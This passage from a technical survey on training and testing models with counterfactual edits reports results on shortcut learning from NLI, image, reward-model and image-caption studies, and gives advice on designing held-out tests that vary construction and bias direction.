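| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised the model's accuracy on insertions by more than four points, but left it 14 points worse on negations than a model trained on no edits. A tester who used only insertions would see only the improvement. On BoolQ, by contrast, training on word replacements also raised accuracy on insertions, from 57.1% to 66.8%. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size, which supports their explanation.

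Word overlap and entailment were more strongly correlated in the crowd-written NLI edits than in existing datasets. Asking people for small edits that change the label doesn't keep overlap fixed, so training on those edits can teach the shortcut that edited-pair tests are meant to detect.

### Partial coverage and wrong labels

Label-preserving edits that change a shortcut can also train a model to ignore it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses what happens when the edits cover only some of a model's shortcuts. In its simplified setup, the genuine evidence and each shortcut have a fixed strength. A prediction is right if the genuine evidence and the shortcuts that point to the right label together outweigh the shortcuts that point to the wrong one.

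Training a model to ignore one shortcut can make it more robust in the worst case but less accurate on particular inputs. Suppose the genuine evidence has strength 2, one shortcut has strength 3, and another has strength 2. When only the stronger shortcut misleads, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the model is right. After the model is trained to ignore the weaker shortcut, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. In the worst case, when both shortcuts mislead, the same training improves the total from −3 to −1.

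Experiments on images showed the same pattern. In one, a network with eight shortcuts was trained on edits that covered four of them. Its accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. An ordinary flip test was also unreliable for finding the shortcuts, because changing one rarely changed the prediction while the others still supported it. In three of five training runs, the test found none. Measuring the change in the model's score revealed all eight.

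Alavi also tested the effect of edits that accidentally change the label. One network classified birds and had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Edits that covered only the background brought accuracy on the hardest group of images to 93.4%. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, accuracy fell to 63.4%. Wrong labels aren't always so damaging. The 656,000 automatically labelled PAWS pairs contain many, yet training BERT on them before training it on human-labelled pairs raised its accuracy on Wikipedia pairs from 90.4% to 91.9%.

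Results for text were modest. For models trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, training on all 12 of Alavi's families of rewrites raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Always answering "entailment" gets 50% on HANS. Choosing among the families automatically gave no further improvement.

### Choosing edits by the model's own behaviour

Other recent methods use the model's responses to decide how to train on edits. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a language model to give answers people prefer. Each training example has a preferred and a rejected answer. DynaCF rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, so the reward model is wrong if its preference flips. The more the score margin between the two answers changes, the less weight the example gets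 in training, down to a minimum of 10%.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled to doing no better than chance. When Liu and colleagues took the measurements and fixed the weights before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, because the examples that will encourage shortcuts can't be identified until the model has learned those shortcuts.

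*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match images and captions using corrected versions of its mistakes. The method takes a wrong image or caption that the model ranked highly and edits it just enough to make it correct. For the query "playing chess alone", for example, it edits a picture of several players to show one. The model then trains on the wrong and corrected versions together. With 107,000 edits, the model ranked a correct caption first for 90.1% of images in the Flickr30K dataset, up from 87.9%. On a second dataset, the gain disappeared when the edits started from random examples instead of mistakes.

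RePair made the model better at the distinctions it had been getting wrong in search, but the model improved only slightly on a separate test of word order and relations. Accuracy on relations between objects rose from 51.6% to 53.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Word-order scores rose by about two points, to 27.5% and 33.2% on two sets of captions.

Edits can also help without any retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one version of the input for each value $s$ of a known shortcut and average the model's predictions:

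$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s), \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1.$$

Here $M(x_s)$ is the prediction for the version with value $s$, and $w_s$ is its weight. In one task, models judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of it. Matton and colleagues trained six models on data where the opinion strongly predicted the label, then reversed the relation in the test data. The chance that a model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one was 6%. Averaging the predictions with equal weights raised this chance to 70%, about the same as retraining on balanced data (69%).

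With fixed weights and perfect edits, the averaged prediction can't change when only the shortcut changes. A flip test with those edits would therefore always give 0%, whether the predictions were good or bad. The method also needs a shortcut with a short list of known values, which word overlap doesn't have. An editor would have to reword each pair at several levels of overlap without changing its meaning.

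### What a held-out test must vary

A model trained on edited pairs should be tested on different kinds of edit. If the training pairs swapped subjects and objects, the test could use passives and relative clauses. Each new construction should appear with both labels, and the tester should score the two versions as a pair. Otherwise, a model that has learned to reject all passives would get full marks on passives that reverse the roles.

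The test pairs should also use new sentences, edited in a different way from the training pairs. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different processes for the two sets, so that an editor's habits in one don't predict the labels in the other. A language model that wrote the training edits is therefore a poor choice for writing the test edits.

The test must also cover both directions of the bias. Training on non-entailments with high overlap may teach a model to treat shared words as evidence against entailment, and such a model would score well on the usual test. Low-overlap pairs with both labels can expose a model that predicts entailment only when words are shared, because it will reject true hypotheses as well as false ones. The test should also include high-overlap entailments, because BERT's accuracy on them fell under product of experts.

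To attribute an improvement to the edits, the tester must compare the model with one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. If a released model's training data are secret, the tester can't make this comparison and has to assume that the model was trained on the public edited pairs, and write new ones.
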